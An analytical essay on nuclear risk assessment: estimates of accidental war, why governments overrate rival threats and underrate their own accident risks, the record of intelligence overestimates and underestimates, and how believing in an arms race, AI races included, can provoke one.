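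Very low estimates deserve suspicion too. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But the calculation behind such an estimate can be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their calculations, so the explosion was far larger than they expected, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

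Suppose engineers calculate a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have missed something and the real risk is 1 in 100. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a thousand times the calculated figure.

### Accidental war compared with a surprise attack

Estimates of the chance of the surprise attack that American alert forces were meant to deter are hard to find. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, reports that Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis "between one in three and even". That estimate covered any war with the Soviet Union, not only one that began with a surprise attack, and it applied to a very unusual month.

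The model's median estimate for accidental war is about the same as the chance of a deliberate attack, if that chance was 1 percent a year, which is only a guess. At the low end of the model's range, accidental war is fifty times less likely than a deliberate attack. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says nuclear weapons could be used by mistake just as easily as on purpose. The past incidents it cites show that errors happen, but not that the two risks are equal.

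Policy, though, should depend on how much each risk would change. Podvig suggested that each country secretly take its forces off alert part of the time, so that an attacker could never know when its forces were vulnerable. In the fault-tree model, if one country does this half the time, the median risk of accidental war falls from 0.9 to 0.7 percent a year. If accidental and deliberate war are equally bad, the change is worthwhile unless it raises the annual chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.2 percentage points.

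A lower alert might well have raised it that much in 1960, when the United States relied on vulnerable bombers. This is harder to believe of 1980, when many warheads were on submarines at sea, as long as orders could reach them. Soviet planners seem to have accepted heavy losses. According to one document that Podvig cites, only about 15 percent of their mobile missile launchers were expected to survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

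This is mainly an argument against launch on warning, not against alerting bombers. The risk from a country's own launch-on-warning policy could plausibly have been as large as the resulting reduction in the threat from its rival, or larger, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish this.

It is also unclear whether anyone in government calculated both. Officials did set numerical limits for some accidents. In 1955 an Army study suggested accepting a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident in the United States, and a 1 in 125 chance for an atomic bomb. Two years later another military office wanted the chance for a hydrogen bomb to be below 1 in 10 million over the weapon's whole life. These numbers were targets rather than measurements, and they didn't cover the chance of a president ordering an attack by mistake.

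Barrett wrote that the United States did not appear to use any one method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that most risk assessments in nuclear arms control rely on intuition and experience. In the defense act for fiscal year 2020, Congress ordered a study of the risk of nuclear war, forty years after the chip failed at NORAD. Somebody may have made such an assessment earlier and kept it secret.

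In 2013 Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who commanded all of the U.S. Air Force's nuclear weapons, told an audience in Washington that "the greatest risk to my force is an accident," according to Lewis and colleagues. He gave no figures, and he was talking about the risk to his force, not the risk of war.

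## Why the same institutions overrate rivals and underrate their own risks

Officers like Kowalski knew that their own weapons could cause a disaster, so ignorance of accidents can't fully explain why institutions worried more about rivals. Researchers have suggested several other causes, including career incentives and secrecy, but most explain only one of the two errors well.

### Blame and reward

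When an analyst misses a threat, the attack exposes the mistake. An exaggeration is much harder to expose, because the rival's secrets usually don't come out and the analyst can credit American preparations if no attack comes. So analysts who care about their careers have a reason to overstate threats.

In 1995 a National Intelligence Estimate forecast that, over the next 15 years, no country besides the major nuclear powers would get a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Republicans in Congress thought this complacent, and Congress set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, which concluded in 1998 that several countries could deploy ICBMs within five years. The 1999 estimate covered what was likely as well as what was possible, but the Arms Control Association notes that it listed the worst case first. The analysts may have found the commission's arguments convincing. But critics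 had attacked the 1995 estimate as too reassuring long before anyone could know whether it was right.

Analysts are sometimes blamed for exaggerating. The WMD Commission criticized them severely over Iraq, but by then the United States had occupied and searched the country, which rarely happens.

A program manager who reports a hazard causes delay and expense right away, and may turn out to be wrong. One who keeps quiet usually gets away with it, since most hazards never cause a disaster. A Knowledge at Wharton article about business mistakes similarly reports that managers see no upside in working out how a chain of errors happened.

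These incentives could produce a double standard even if everyone judged the evidence perfectly. Suppose an analyst loses 1 unit of reputation for a false warning, 10 for a missed threat, and none for a correct warning. The analyst does best to warn whenever the threat is more than about 9 percent likely to be real. A manager might lose 5 units for a false warning, because it delays the program, but only 2 on average for ignoring a real hazard, because the manager seldom gets caught. The manager does best to stay quiet unless the hazard is more than about 71 percent likely to be real.

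The numbers are invented and the evidence for the theory is mostly anecdotal, but it predicts both errors without assuming that anyone is irrational. Elected officials may face similar incentives. Phillips-Robins cites the argument that voters will not reward politicians for spending money now to prevent a disaster in half a century. That alone would lead politicians to neglect distant foreign threats too, but it is easier to campaign against a rival, as Kennedy did in 1960, than against a faulty chip.

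### Estimates from people with an interest

The people who know most about a threat often make their living by countering it. According to the Arms Control Association, the U.S. government often assesses foreign missile defenses by hiring firms that could win contracts to defeat them. These firms understand the technology, which is a good reason to hire them, but they stand to profit from an alarming assessment. AI companies may be in a similar position when they advise governments about foreign competitors.

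When one organization estimates the rival threat and also vouches for the safety of its own program, self-interest would tend to make it overestimate the threat and underestimate its own risks. The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and its officers led the review of missile warning after the false alarms of 1980.

Self-interest is hard to prove as the cause of any particular estimate, as the Arms Control Association admits about the Air Force. People who already fear a rival may choose careers in building weapons against it, in which case the fear came before the interest. Self-interest alone also doesn't explain why politicians listened to the Air Force rather than the Army and Navy, which stood to gain from low missile estimates. Perhaps the politicians, too, expected more blame for ignoring a real threat than for believing a false one.

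### Reading hostility into a rival

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders see a rival's actions as more planned and coordinated than they are. When the rival does something hostile, leaders tend to attribute it to the rival's aims and overlook their own part in provoking it. According to Harvard Magazine's summary of "Why Hawks Win" (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that common biases lead national leaders to exaggerate an adversary's evil intentions and to be too optimistic when fighting starts.

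Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, describe the experiments behind this. In the best known, which Edward Jones and Victor Harris published in 1967, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Some readers believed the writers had chosen their positions, while others believed the positions had been assigned. Even the second group thought the writers largely meant what they had written. On a scale from 10 to 70, the average guesses for the two kinds of essay were about 42 points apart when writers had a choice and 21 points apart when they had none. Readers did allow for the assignment, but only about half as much as they should have. Kahneman and Renshon's statement that the assignment made only a minor difference therefore seems too strong.

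Psychologists have repeated this result many times. A related claim, that people explain their own behavior by circumstances and other people's by character, has weaker support. Bertram Malle combined 173 studies in 2006 and found almost no such difference overall, but he did find one for bad events, which matter most between rivals. Kahneman and Renshon also cite interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, who tended to blame an adversary's hostile acts on its character but to explain its friendly acts by its circumstances.

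Thinking harder may make this worse. In another experiment, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives and strategies of other players in a computer game became more suspicious of their partners and more confident in their mistaken judgments. Intelligence analysts also imagine rivals' motives as part of their work. They have far more evidence than the players had, so the comparison is loose, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that long study of a rival will by itself correct an exaggerated fear.

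People also discount reassuring or helpful things that a rival says. Israeli Jews thought less of a real Israeli peace plan when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. William Odom's dismissal of Brezhnev's letter about the 1979 false alarm may be another example.

### Confidence in one's own side

Overconfidence could explain why people underrate the risks of their own programs. Kahneman and Renshon describe an experiment in which people who pressed a button believed they were controlling the color on a screen, when a computer was choosing it. People also bet more willingly on a die when they roll it themselves. In one survey, people who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, although only about a third of such businesses succeed.

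Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors rated themselves as better teachers than the average at their institution. They could all be right if a few terrible teachers lowered the average, though Kahneman and Renshon call the result a statistical impossibility. Most drivers may likewise be right to expect fewer accidents than average, if a few reckless drivers have most of the accidents.

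A bigger problem is that overconfident people should underrate their rivals too. Kahneman and Renshon themselves report that people discount their competitors' skills and tend to predict what they want to happen. In a wargame they describe, players were generally too optimistic about how they would do against the others. Those who made unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident, though the effect was statistically significant only for men. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists, by contrast, thought Germany might be two years ahead of them.

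One way to avoid this problem is to separate what a rival wants from what it can do. In the missile gap, American analysts misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted and so overestimated how many missiles they had. Separating the two would not have helped with the German bomb, because Hitler's intentions were as bad as the scientists thought.

Kahneman and Renshon also suggest that planners forget to allow for the chance that a war will never happen. In the experiment they cite, people imagined a game with a 75 percent chance of ending at once with nothing. If it continued, they could have either $30 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $45, and they had to choose before the game began. Seventy-four percent chose the $30. But when researchers described the same options as a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, 58 percent preferred the chance of $45. In the first version, people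 seem to have ignored the chance that the game would end at once.

In the same way, planners can overvalue a weapon that would certainly help in a war if they neglect the odds of war and how the weapon might change those odds. The same mistake should lead them to overvalue safety measures too, since a backup computer is certainly useful once the main one fails. It would favor weapons over safety only if planners habitually started by assuming an enemy attack rather than an accident, and that habit would still need explaining.

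Overestimating a rival may itself lead officials to underestimate the risks of their own program. Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported in 2000 that people who read about the large benefits of a technology such as nuclear power tended to judge its risks as lower, even though they had learned nothing new about them. A frightening rival makes a weapons program seem more beneficial, so officials who react as these participants did will also see the program as safer. This is speculative, because the experiment did not involve officials or weapons.

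Kahneman and Renshon noticed the pattern by chance while listing biases and found no deep reason for it. They admit that Europe's politicians should have been more suspicious of Hitler in the 1930s, and they offer the biases as hypotheses to check against what leaders believed at the time.

### Accidents in complex organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of such a system can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and a failure spreads before the operators understand it. Adding safety devices may not help much, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

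Other researchers asked why some organizations do dangerous work with very few accidents. *The Opposite of Complacent* (Luce, 2019) traces this approach, called high-reliability theory, to researchers at Berkeley. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among other cases, and credited backup systems, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first.

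Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*, using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more dangerous incidents than the public knew about, and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. That history had looked like a hard case for Perrow because there had been no accidental nuclear explosion or war.

One of Sagan's cases involves a bomber that the Air Force kept flying near the warning radar at Thule as a backup. If the base stopped communicating, the crew could check whether it still existed. In January 1968, the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the base, or if a bomb had gone off, American commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

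Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that nothing of the kind happened, and near-misses are compatible with either theory. Sagan's point about learning may better explain the double standard. Officers who expect blame for an accident have reason to conceal it or describe it as a success for the safeguards, so their superiors hear too little about the danger.

Neither theory explains why anyone would overrate a rival. In fact, an official who accepted Perrow's argument should expect the rival's complicated weapons to go wrong too.

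### Near-misses taken for successes

Tinsley, a management professor, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that many, perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near-misses. This suggests that organizations miss chances to learn, though it does not show that most near-misses lead to disasters. For example, foam had struck space shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, and then a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. According to Design World, the risk analyst Peter Madsen found that NASA recorded and used near-misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Columbia's last flight came during a period when people reported few near-misses.

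In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, to failure, or to a near-miss in which luck averted failure. Participants rated the lucky manager and the successful one similarly, and only the manager who failed got a significantly different rating. A manager who takes a dangerous shortcut and gets away with it may therefore face no penalty, which strengthens the incentive to keep quiet.

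In further experiments, people who had information about near-misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds of failure. They also considered the explanation that people had lowered their estimate, which could be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a maneuver has a 5 percent or a 40 percent chance of failing, for an average of 22.5 percent. If it then works three times, the lower figure becomes about four times as likely as the higher one, and the average falls to about 12 percent.

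Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks after a near-miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. They studied decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Harold Brown took the first view in 1979, when he told Carter that the warning system had corrected its errors in time. The GAO later took the second.

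People can feel safer and still take precautions. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents thought the danger had fallen, yet more of them intended to take precautions. People don't always act on such intentions, but NORAD did build a new test center after the 1979 alarm, even though Brown had described the alarm reassuringly.

Airlines seem to learn from near-misses better than most organizations do. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study of data from 1990 to 2007, in which Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines learned from a near-miss when it belonged to a recognized category and people knew that events in that category had caused accidents before. A false missile warning can meet the first condition but not the second, because no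 false warning has ever caused a nuclear war. If nuclear commands learn the way airlines do, they will find it hardest to learn about the most serious accident, a nuclear war started by a false warning.

*Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, based on a field study and two laboratory experiments, reports that people become more concerned after a terrorist attack nearly succeeds, but that this concern fades. So at least at first, people do not seem to treat an enemy's failed attack as a success. This fits the double standard, though a fair test would compare reactions to failed attacks and to accidents in the same experiment.

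### Secrecy

Secrecy makes all these mistakes harder to correct. It hid the small size of the Soviet missile force and the false alarm at Volk Field. It also kept information from people who might have objected, such as the RAND analysts who no longer received the CIA's estimates and the Los Alamos scientists who did not know why Rotblat had left. Governments have a decent reason for some of this secrecy, since an enemy that learned of a fault in a warning system could exploit it.

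Whether secrecy raises or lowers estimates, though, depends largely on what people assume about the things they cannot see. The secrecy of the Manhattan Project probably helped lead the Germans to underestimate their rivals. American analysts, by contrast, refused to take a lack of evidence of Soviet missile bases as proof that there were none. An official who takes a lack of known accidents as proof of safety makes the opposite assumption.

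People inside a program also see its delays and breakdowns every day, while a rival like Khrushchev shows them only successes. That would make them overrate the rival, but it should also make them more aware of their own risks.

### Whether fearing enemies more is simply reasonable

The two errors may not have a common cause. If fear of blame makes analysts exaggerate threats, while near-misses make commanders complacent, the errors will occur together just because the same government employs both. Psychology also may not fully explain why institutions overrate rivals. If everyone were prone to do so, German officials should have feared an Allied bomb more than they did.

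Perhaps officials would fear enemies more than accidents even without biases or bad incentives, because an enemy looks for weak points. If the United States had protected its bombers against ICBMs but not against submarine missiles, Soviet planners could have exploited the gap, whereas chip failures are not timed to do the most damage. Engineers who find a hazard can often fix it for good, but an enemy may answer each new defense with a new weapon. This explanation also fits the great effort the United States put into learning the truth about its rivals, from the Alsos mission to spy satellites, since officials who only wanted an excuse to build weapons would have had little reason to look.

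The argument is much worse at explaining why officials neglected cheap precautions at home. NORAD could have logged its false warnings at almost no cost and without weakening any defense against the Soviet Union, but it kept no such log before June 1980. Accidents are also less random than the argument assumes. The fighters at Volk Field were in danger because commanders had moved them there during a crisis, when a mistake was most likely to start a war.

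It may be reasonable to act on a small chance of attack, but that is no reason for analysts to overestimate it. It is hard to tell from the German bomb and the missile gap whether analysts usually overestimate threats, because both cases are famous largely as overestimates.

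## How often rival threats are overestimated and underestimated

Americans have badly underestimated their rivals as well as overestimated them. The table lists some of the best-known errors since 1945. Most of the Soviet figures come from Garthoff, and the expected date of the first Soviet bomb comes from *(W)Archives* (Houghton, 2014). *Increasing Nuclear Threats through Strategic Missile Defense* (Thielmann, 2020) compares the missile warnings of the 1990s with what followed.

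| Subject and date of estimate | Estimate | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb, late 1940s | Most likely in 1953 | Tested in August 1949 | Four years too late |
| Soviet heavy bombers, 1955–57 | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | About five times too high |
| Soviet medium-range missile launchers, 1960 | Leveling off at 250 | 709 in 1964 | Nearly two-thirds too low |
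| Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1970, 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 | About half the real number at best |
| Soviet Backfire bombers in 1984, Team B, 1976 | 500 | 235 | More than twice too high |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment, before 1991 | No large effort using magnets | Inspectors found one in 1991 | Missed almost entirely |
| North Korean ICBM, Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | First flight about five years after a decision | First flight in 2017 | Up to 14 years too early |

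### The bomber gap, Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission

The bomber gap came just before the missile gap and had similar causes. From 1955 to 1957, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to build 700 to 800 heavy bombers that could reach the United States. They knew little about Soviet aircraft production, so they based their forecasts on what they thought the Soviet military would need. In 1954 they also forecast that the Soviet air force, which had no experience refueling bombers in flight, would have 850 tankers for this by 1959, but it acquired about 70. The bomber forecasts caused a public outcry, which died down by 1958, after CIA analysts had studied U-2 photographs of the factories and lowered the forecasts.

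By the mid-1970s, critics of arms control thought the official estimates had become too complacent. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a panel of outside hard-liners use the same secret data to write a competing estimate. This panel, Team B, expected more than twice as many Backfire bombers as the Soviet Union built, and a mobile missile defense that the Soviets never fielded. It also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. When Team B found no evidence that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without sound, it treated the lack of evidence as a bad sign. It described an accelerating military buildup just after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of defense spending.

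Garthoff, a severe critic of Team B, concludes that virtually all of its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He also thinks Team B had little direct effect on the estimates, which were too high anyway. Every year from 1974 to 1986, U.S. intelligence agencies overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. They also believed that Soviet defense spending was growing by 4 or 5 percent a year, until CIA analysts found in 1982 that the rate was about 2 percent.

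The Rumsfeld Commission warned in 1998 that North Korea or Iran could test a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within ten. It added that the United States might not know about such a decision. Six weeks later, North Korea unexpectedly launched a three-stage rocket, which failed to put a satellite in orbit but made the warning look right. By the report's fifth anniversary, none of the three countries had tested an ICBM. North Korea first tested one in July 2017, and Iran had not tested one by 2020.

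Strictly speaking, the commission may not have been wrong. It estimated how long a determined country would need to build an ICBM, and if Iran never decided to build one, the five years never began. But this also made the warning almost impossible to refute, since the lack of a missile might only mean that the decision had come later. As a forecast, the warning was far too early. The 1995 estimate that had so annoyed Republicans in Congress was right in its 15-year forecast.

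### Underestimates of the Soviet Union and Iraq

President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, and General Groves thought it would take 20 years. The intelligence agencies came closer, but according to the Jewish Policy Center, six weeks before the first Soviet test they still thought it was at least two years away. American atomic intelligence did much better against Germany. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson writes that Houghton's book attributes this to Groves having controlled all the work on Germany, while the effort against the Soviet Union was much less centralized.

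After the missile gap, analysts gradually went from overestimating the Soviet missile force to underestimating it. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (March 1963) contains both errors. It predicted 250 to 325 ICBM launchers by mid-1964, but deployment leveled off at 209. For 1967 it predicted only "some hundreds", but by mid-1967 there were nearly 700 launchers, and the number was rising fast.

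The forecasts stayed too low for years. In 1964 even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, expected no more than 900 Soviet launchers by mid-1970, about a third fewer than the actual number. Analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and would then stop. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had already chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. If Ellsberg's account is right, McNamara had built far more than he thought necessary, so it should not have been hard to imagine Soviet leaders doing the same.

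Iraq is a later example of both errors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a much larger nuclear program than Western governments had known about, including an attempt to enrich uranium with giant magnets. Analysts who remembered this had good reason to avoid underestimating Iraq again, which may help explain why they overestimated its nuclear program before the 2003 invasion.

Something similar seems to have happened with Soviet missiles. Garthoff thinks the low forecasts of the 1960s led to the heightened alarm of the 1970s. If analysts tend to overcorrect like this, their errors could average out to almost zero over several decades and still be large at any given time.

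The errors also depended on which weapons Americans were worried about. In the 1950s, the agencies overestimated the number of heavy bombers that could reach the United States but underestimated the number of medium bombers meant for Europe and Asia. They expected about 700 medium bombers, and by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Between 1959 and 1961 they also greatly underestimated the medium-range missile force that the Soviet Union was deploying. Garthoff calls this mirror-imaging. American analysts cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean and assumed that Soviet planners did too, but those planners faced NATO forces close to their borders.

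### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Selected cases can support either conclusion. Tilden (2026), in *Contriving Imaginary Gaps in Nuclear Deterrence*, opposes demands for new weapons and cites the missile gap and Team B to argue that today's "deterrence gap" with Russia and China is another invention. The Jewish Policy Center, which complains that presidents have never used force to stop a hostile state from getting the bomb, concludes that American intelligence has never correctly predicted when such a state would get nuclear weapons. It cites the surprise of the first Soviet bomb, the failure to predict India's test in 1974 and a Syrian reactor that the United States learned about from Israel. Both lists are broadly accurate, but they can't show how often analysts are wrong because they leave out the estimates that were right.

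Correct estimates seldom become famous. Hardly anyone remembers that the 1995 missile forecast came true. Mistakes become famous when they lead to a war or an arms buildup, or leave a country open to a surprise attack, so neither overestimates nor underestimates are consistently better known. The German bomb can be classed as either a mistake or a success. It is the standard example of a mistaken sprint, but Houghton counts the intelligence work against Germany as a great success because it eventually found the truth.

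### Studies that count the estimates

A few researchers have tried to count all the estimates of a certain kind, including the correct ones. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries would seek nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent were correct. Readers can calculate the number of each kind of error from the percentages in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

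| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly predicted that a country would seek nuclear weapons | 18 of 32 | 8 of 51 |
| Wrongly predicted that it would not | 4 of 11 | 13 of 105 |

In 1957 and 1958, when estimates of Soviet missiles were highest, false alarms outnumbered misses by more than four to one. In the 1960s, misses outnumbered false alarms. Miller thinks analysts had learned from their early failures.

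However, most of these countries were not rivals. West Germany and Japan account for 20 judgments each, and China for 15. Miller's statistics suggest that analysts were less likely to miss a nuclear program in an adversary than in other countries, but do not clearly show that they were more likely to imagine one.

Other counts contradict each other. Alex Bollfrass, who searched American, British and German archives, reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programs were correct well over 90 percent of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. But *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on 16 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons, found that the United States overestimated their programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right.

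Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. A study that includes countries with no interest in nuclear weapons will find many easy successes. One of Miller's correct judgments, for example, was about Denmark. That could explain why the accuracy rates differ, but not why the errors run in opposite directions. Perhaps analysts are slow to notice a program and then expect it to advance too quickly, so the direction of the errors depends on which judgments a study counts. This is a guess, and the first Soviet bomb does not fit it.

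Bollfrass (2022), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, looked more closely at how three countries' agencies had assessed India and Argentina. The agencies did not habitually exaggerate the danger, except when they expected an arms race. Two cases are a small sample, but the exception matters. A government considering a crash program usually believes it is in a race, so its analysts may be least reliable when it most needs them.

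The president's views may matter too. Latham, in *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, compared secret American estimates of the Soviet nuclear arsenal with figures that became available after the Cold War. The more hawkish the president, the more the estimates erred upward. Latham measured hawkishness partly from speeches that presidents made before they could see any secret reports, so the reports could not have influenced them. Still, only nine presidents served during the Cold War, and Latham cannot fully rule out that bad relations with Moscow explain the result.

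Pressure to please a president can also lead to underestimates. During the Vietnam War, the Johnson administration believed that American firepower was wearing the enemy down, and military analysts persistently undercounted the guerrillas. Latham describes how Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, found that captured documents contradicted the count for one province by a factor of ten, and how his superiors shelved his memo about it.

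The largest study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that various statements were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true less than 60 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. The officials were overconfident in both directions but more inclined to accept false statements than to reject true ones. Friedman suggests that this tendency may help explain threat inflation.

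Being too ready to believe a statement might lead officials to overestimate a rival, but only if the statement is alarming. Friedman asked about the chance that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and someone too ready to believe that would have been too hopeful. Officials may overrate a threat if they start by asking whether the rival is racing, and underrate it if they start by asking whether the rival has given up. The officials were also giving quick answers to a survey, and professional analysis can be quite different. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident.

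Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies. Garthoff thinks Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated how aggressive and capable the West was, and Soviet leaders wrongly suspected the United States of keeping a secret biological weapons program. But nobody seems to have counted Soviet estimates in the same way.

These studies do not support the claim that governments generally overestimate their rivals. The evidence is better, though still limited, that they do so when they already expect a race.

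### Hindsight

Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on mistaken sprints, has also given its warning to people who work on AI. He worries that well-meaning experts will convince themselves that a rival is sprinting toward AGI when it isn't, and start their own sprint. Some readers objected that the people who made the earlier decisions had acted reasonably given what they knew. The readers argued that a murderous dictatorship might have built the first atomic bomb, and that after Sputnik it was plausible that the Soviet Union would dominate in missiles.

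Belfield largely agreed. He had wanted to show that a country could sprint by mistake, so that people would check whether they were really in a race. He had not tried to find out whether this happened more often than countries failing to sprint when they should have. He also pointed out that the American programs continued after better information arrived.

This reply is reasonable, but it limits the conclusions the two cases can support. If a mistake is possible and would be very harmful, it is worth spending money to find out what the rival is doing, but the possibility of a mistake does not make the next alarm likely to be false.

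A long list of sprints against rivals that were never racing would not prove that officials had judged badly. Suppose a government faces ten separate threats, each with a 10 percent chance of being real, and responding to each is justified at those odds. On average, nine of the responses will turn out to have been unnecessary, even though all ten decisions were right.

Judging the officials requires comparing the odds they gave with how often they were right. The scientists who feared a German bomb in 1942 mostly gave no odds, and their fear was reasonable. The missile gap estimates are harder to excuse as errors visible only in hindsight. The agencies had admitted in August 1960 that they had little evidence, so their range of figures should have been wide enough to include a very small Soviet force.

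### When it makes sense to lean high

If missing a real threat would do much more harm than responding to a false one, it is rational to respond to threats that are probably not real. Suppose a response causes a loss of 5 units but would prevent a loss of 100 if the threat is real. Responding is then worthwhile whenever the threat has more than a 5 percent chance of being real. A government that follows this rule will have few disasters, and it should accept that it will also have many false alarms.

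But this is a reason for officials to act on a low probability, not for analysts to report a higher one than they believe. If analysts believe the chance is 3 percent and report 6 to be safe, officials using the 5 percent threshold will respond to a threat too unlikely to justify the response. The low threshold already allows for the danger of missing a threat, so raising the estimate counts that danger twice.

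The threshold also depends on counting all the losses from a response. Suppose the same response raises the chance of an accident at home, adding an expected loss of 20. The total is then 25, and the threat must be at least 25 percent likely to justify the response. A 10 percent threat now falls well short, but officials who leave out the accident will still believe that acting on it is prudent.

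After the Rumsfeld Commission's warning, the United States had to decide whether to build a national missile defense, which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union had banned. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in June 2002. Thielmann argues that exaggerated forecasts of North Korean, Iranian and Iraqi missiles were critical in winning support for the withdrawal. Russia then abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The United States also hurried to install its first interceptors in Alaska without properly testing the silos. Water leaked in, and replacing the silos cost half a billion dollars.

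President Clinton had faced the same decision in September 2000, with the same forecasts. His administration considered how serious the threat was, what a defense would cost and whether the technology worked. It also considered whether the country would be safer overall, given how Russia and China were likely to respond. Clinton did not publicly challenge the forecasts, but he decided against deployment.

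## How acting on a belief in a race changes the rival

A crash program can change what a rival does, as Clinton's officials recognized when they reviewed missile defense. The American effort to beat Germany to the atomic bomb led to a race with the Soviet Union. It gave the Soviets a strong reason to build their own bomb, as Mateusz points out, and Soviet spies at Los Alamos supplied much of the design.

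### The security dilemma and deterrence

The political scientist John Herz described the underlying problem in 1950 and called it the security dilemma. A government cannot be sure what another intends, so it arms for its own safety. The other then feels less safe and arms too. Both can end up poorer and more frightened even if neither ever wanted to attack.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Early ICBMs met both conditions. They stood in the open and took a long time to fuel, so they were much more useful for striking first than for retaliating, whatever their owners intended.

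A false belief in a race can become true when a country acts on it. Suppose one country wrongly thinks that another has a crash program, so it starts its own. The other country sees this and starts one too. Analysts in the first country now find real evidence of a race and conclude that they were right, although their own government started it. Arbel and Tokson (2026) warn in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that talk of an AI race could have this effect.

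People who believe in deterrence, by contrast, think that an ambitious rival will build weapons anyway, and that restraint will look like weakness and invite it to advance. Jervis thought each view was right about some rivals. Reassurance would have been wasted on Hitler, for example. Under both views a rival will arm, so observers cannot tell from its weapons alone whether it is ambitious or afraid.

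### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

By September 1961 American officials knew that the missile gap did not exist. On October 21 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made the American advantage public in a speech to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* notes that Kennedy had approved the speech. Gilpatric said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he linked the speech to the dispute over access to Berlin and to talks among the NATO allies.

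In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali says Khrushchev bluffed about his missiles because he feared the United States would exploit his weakness. Another panelist, John Prados, adds that the Soviets had recruited an American colonel with access to the intelligence estimates, so Khrushchev could find out whether his bluff was working. The bluff worked, but it gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles, which left him further behind.

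Naftali argues that the speech helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet records show Khrushchev telling his colleagues afterward that war was now possible and that the Americans would use their strength to force concessions, as he himself had been trying to do. In 1962 he put pressure on the United States around the world, rather than backing off until his new missiles were ready, and sent Cuba the shorter-range missiles he had in abundance. Naftali finds it odd that nobody in Washington seems to have suggested calling the bluff privately, since the Kennedys had a secret channel to Khrushchev.

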